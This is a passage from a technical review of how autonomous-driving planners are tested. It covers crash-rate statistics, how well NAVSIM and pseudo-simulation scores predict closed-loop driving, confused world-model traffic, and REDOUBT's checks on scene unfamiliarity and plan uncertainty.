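| 200 drives of one mile | 200 | 15,000 | 3,700 |
| Enough to rule out a worse rate than humans' | 739,000 | 4.06 | 1 |

A system that crashed a thousand times as often as a human driver would still have about a 90% chance of completing all 200 highway drives. Ruling out a crash rate above the human one would take about 5.7 million such drives without a crash. Ruling out a serious-injury rate above Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury.

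The real uncertainty is larger when the trials aren't independent, as when a test repeats the same few road layouts.

Testing only dangerous situations is far more efficient. Suppose that another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and a planner handles 200 short simulations of such cut-ins without a crash. Its failure rate per cut-in is at most about 1.5%, so cut-ins should cause at most 1.5 crashes per million miles, which is below the total human crash rate. But the calculation covers only one hazard, requires a good estimate of how often it occurs, and assumes that the simulated cut-ins are as difficult as real ones.

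### Whether cheaper tests rank planners correctly

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so researchers often score planners on recordings instead. The traditional measure is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. It performed badly in Goff and colleagues' comparison, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues found the same problem more widely in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). Across seven published systems, the rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. Lower error should mean better driving, so a negative correlation is expected, but one this weak could easily arise by chance with only seven systems.

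A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, asks the planner for one four-second path and simulates what happens if the car follows it. The other cars replay their recorded movements. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12,

where NC is for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to any collision, C for comfort, and EP for progress. All five lie between 0 and 1, so an at-fault collision can reduce the entire score to zero. A car that made no progress but did everything else perfectly would still score 7/12, or 0.58. An uncertainty penalty that made a car much too hesitant could therefore look acceptable.

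Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM results with closed-loop driving scores on Bench2Drive, the set of CARLA routes used to test RaWMPC. The driving score multiplies the completed share of each route by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Eight systems had both sets of results:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
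|---|---|
| Whole score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The whole score is a useful guide, although with only eight systems the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.55. In a sample this small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the last three rows are compatible with no relationship. The eight systems also had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100. The weak correlation for collisions means that small improvements in NAVSIM's collision score are poor evidence of better closed-loop driving, not that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

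SafeDrive, a planner designed to avoid collisions and lane departures, had the best collision score of the eight. It ranked third overall on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. If they are right, uncertainty penalties might lower closed-loop scores in the same way, but their data make this explanation doubtful. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score, ahead of two planners that beat it in closed-loop driving. The comparison also used the version of Bench2Drive that leaves slow-driving penalties out of the driving score.

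The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 73.86 under scoring rules that don't penalize slow driving and 65.89 under rules that do. Researchers could reach different conclusions about the same cautious planner depending on which rules they used.

Closed-loop results can also be too noisy to rank planners. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through highway work zones, two planners scored 0.65 and 0.63 on a single run of 85 simulated routes, so the paper does not rank them. One drove more aggressively, and the other committed fewer infractions for the distance it covered. Replaying recorded drives would have hidden this tradeoff, because the recording fixes the car's progress.

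### Testing recovery without a full simulation

NAVSIM's original test starts every plan from a position that a human driver actually reached, so it doesn't measure whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) add a second stage in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before testing any planner, they generate camera images showing the view from positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side and at various distances along the road. The planner plans once from the real image and once from each generated one. The second-stage score is an average over the generated positions, with the most weight on those close to where the planner's first plan ended. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

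For example, if a planner scores 0.9 from the human's position but averages 0.5 from the positions its own plan would lead to, it receives a score of 0.45.

Cao and colleagues compared this test with closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. The linear correlation was 0.89, versus 0.83 when they scored only one plan from the recorded position, so testing recovery improves the predictions. The test needs about a sixth as many interactions as the full simulation. The planners ranged from simple rules, such as holding a constant speed, to trained networks. A high correlation over such a wide range doesn't guarantee that the test can separate two good planners that differ only in an uncertainty penalty.

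The generated positions also stay fairly close to normal driving. Cao and colleagues match each one to a similar human trajectory and discard any that would already put the car in a collision or off the road. This makes the images and movements plausible, but it excludes the most extreme off-distribution states. The unpenalized highway policies of 2019 reached states much further from normal driving than a car 2 m to one side of its usual path.

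### When reactive traffic doesn't react

Letting other cars respond, instead of replaying their logged motion, greatly reduced MPUR's measured failure rate. But *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that replays recorded traffic around the tested car, warns that the algorithms controlling reactive traffic can be unstable or unrealistic. This especially matters when a world model generates the traffic, since the model can mispredict how drivers respond.

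In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) measured these mistakes in three world models. Researchers usually judge such models by a realism score based on features such as speed, distance to other objects and collisions. For that score, the model controls every vehicle, including the one that would be the tested car. Schofield and colleagues repeated the simulations with the tested car following its recorded path instead.

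In one scene, the model predicted that the tested car would drive through an intersection. The car instead stopped at a yellow light, as it had in the recording, and the simulated car behind drove into it. The model had learned to produce traffic in which all the vehicles' movements fit together, and failed when one vehicle did not move as predicted. A policy trained in such traffic could learn that stopping at yellow lights is dangerous. An uncertainty penalty would help only if the model was uncertain about the car behind.

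Schofield and colleagues counted a simulation as confused if forcing the recorded path lowered its realism by more than 0.05:

| World model | Realism score | Confused simulations |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scores better than TrafficBots on the usual measure of realism, but its confusion rate was more than twice as high. A good realism score is therefore not enough to show that a world model is suitable for training or testing a planner. Confusion was also more common among the vehicles that directly affect the tested car. When Schofield and colleagues added these vehicles to their evaluation, TrafficBots' confusion rate rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

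When training TrafficBots, they reduced the problem by giving each vehicle a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's predictions, so the model had to adapt to vehicles it didn't control. The confusion rate fell to 7.2%, while the realism score barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.655.

These findings may also help explain why reactive tests produce conflicting results. Sobal and colleagues found different failure rates for the same highway policy depending on which learned policies drove the other cars. Reactive traffic can be safer to drive in than real traffic, as it may have been in that study, or more dangerous, as in the yellow-light example. Measuring how often the simulated drivers respond wrongly would help researchers decide how much to trust a test's crash rate.

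### From simulation to roads and real arms

These comparisons all measure how well one simulated or recorded test predicts another, so a high correlation may partly reflect flaws the tests share. For example, NAVSIM and closed-loop simulators could rank a planner similarly because both score it higher for exploiting unrealistic drivers.

Goff and colleagues tested policies in a simulator and with real users, but their results can't establish how well simulation predicts road driving, because the two policies they deployed were almost tied in simulation and there are no field results for the one that failed in simulation. To measure this, a study would need to test several policies of clearly different quality on real roads, under supervision.

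Robot arms are better suited to such a study because their failures do less damage, but the manipulation experiments described earlier provide very little evidence of this kind. Seo and colleagues compared a safety filter with and without an uncertainty limit, and the limit reduced failures both in simulation and on the real arm. However, with only two filters to rank, simulation and the real arm would agree half the time by chance.

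Ranking more policies would quickly strengthen the evidence. With ten policies tested both in simulation and on hardware, a rank correlation above about 0.65 would be significant at the 5% level. Each policy would still need enough physical attempts to measure its success rate.

### Confident plans in unfamiliar scenes

Simulated tests can also examine whether a car recognizes when its plan is unsafe. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *REDOUBT*, argue that a car should check how unfamiliar the scene is and, separately, how uncertain its plan is. Their system treats a plan as safe only if the scene is familiar and the plan is certain:

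| Scene | Plan | Treated as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | Driving straight through an intersection |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Turning left through dense traffic |
| Unfamiliar | Certain | Unsafe | Turning across traffic, a maneuver missing from the training data |
| Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Leaving the road at a drop-off area |

The case in the third row is a serious problem for uncertainty penalties. If the planner assigns low uncertainty to a bad plan in an unfamiliar scene, an uncertainty penalty will barely raise that plan's cost. Penalizing the unfamiliarity of the current scene wouldn't help either, because every candidate plan starts from the same scene. The penalty would add the same amount to each plan's cost and leave the ranking unchanged. A measure of unfamiliarity is more useful as a trigger for slowing down or handing over control.

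REDOUBT uses both signals as triggers rather than adding them to the planner's cost. For the scene, it estimates how likely the current scene is under a statistical model of the training scenes. For the plan, it combines the planner's probabilities for its candidate paths with a network's prediction of whether the car will collide or leave the road. That network learned from distances to obstacles and road edges, so it is more like the collision predictor in Wang's navigation test than like ensemble disagreement.

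Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested REDOUBT with four existing planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator. They defined unfamiliar scenes as the rarer half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types, which together make up only 5% of the data. In reactive traffic, REDOUBT caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, compared with 65.7% for an existing method that checks only the scene and 55.3% for checking only the plan.

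"Potentially unsafe" includes every unfamiliar scene, even if the car drove through it without a problem. The paper assigns 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points to unfamiliar scenes with confident plans, but defines that group as scenes without a driving violation. The 10.7 points therefore don't show how often confident plans lead to crashes. The case for the third row rests on individual examples and on the reasonable argument that a planner may be wrong in situations it hasn't seen. The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a system that flagged every scene would catch every unsafe case.

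The separate results for each signal show how large that problem is. In reactive traffic, averaged over the four planners, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scenes also accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones. A threshold that caught 95% of at-fault collisions also flagged 58% of the drives without one, so a car that used it to hand control to a human would do so in more than half of the drives it could have completed without such a collision.
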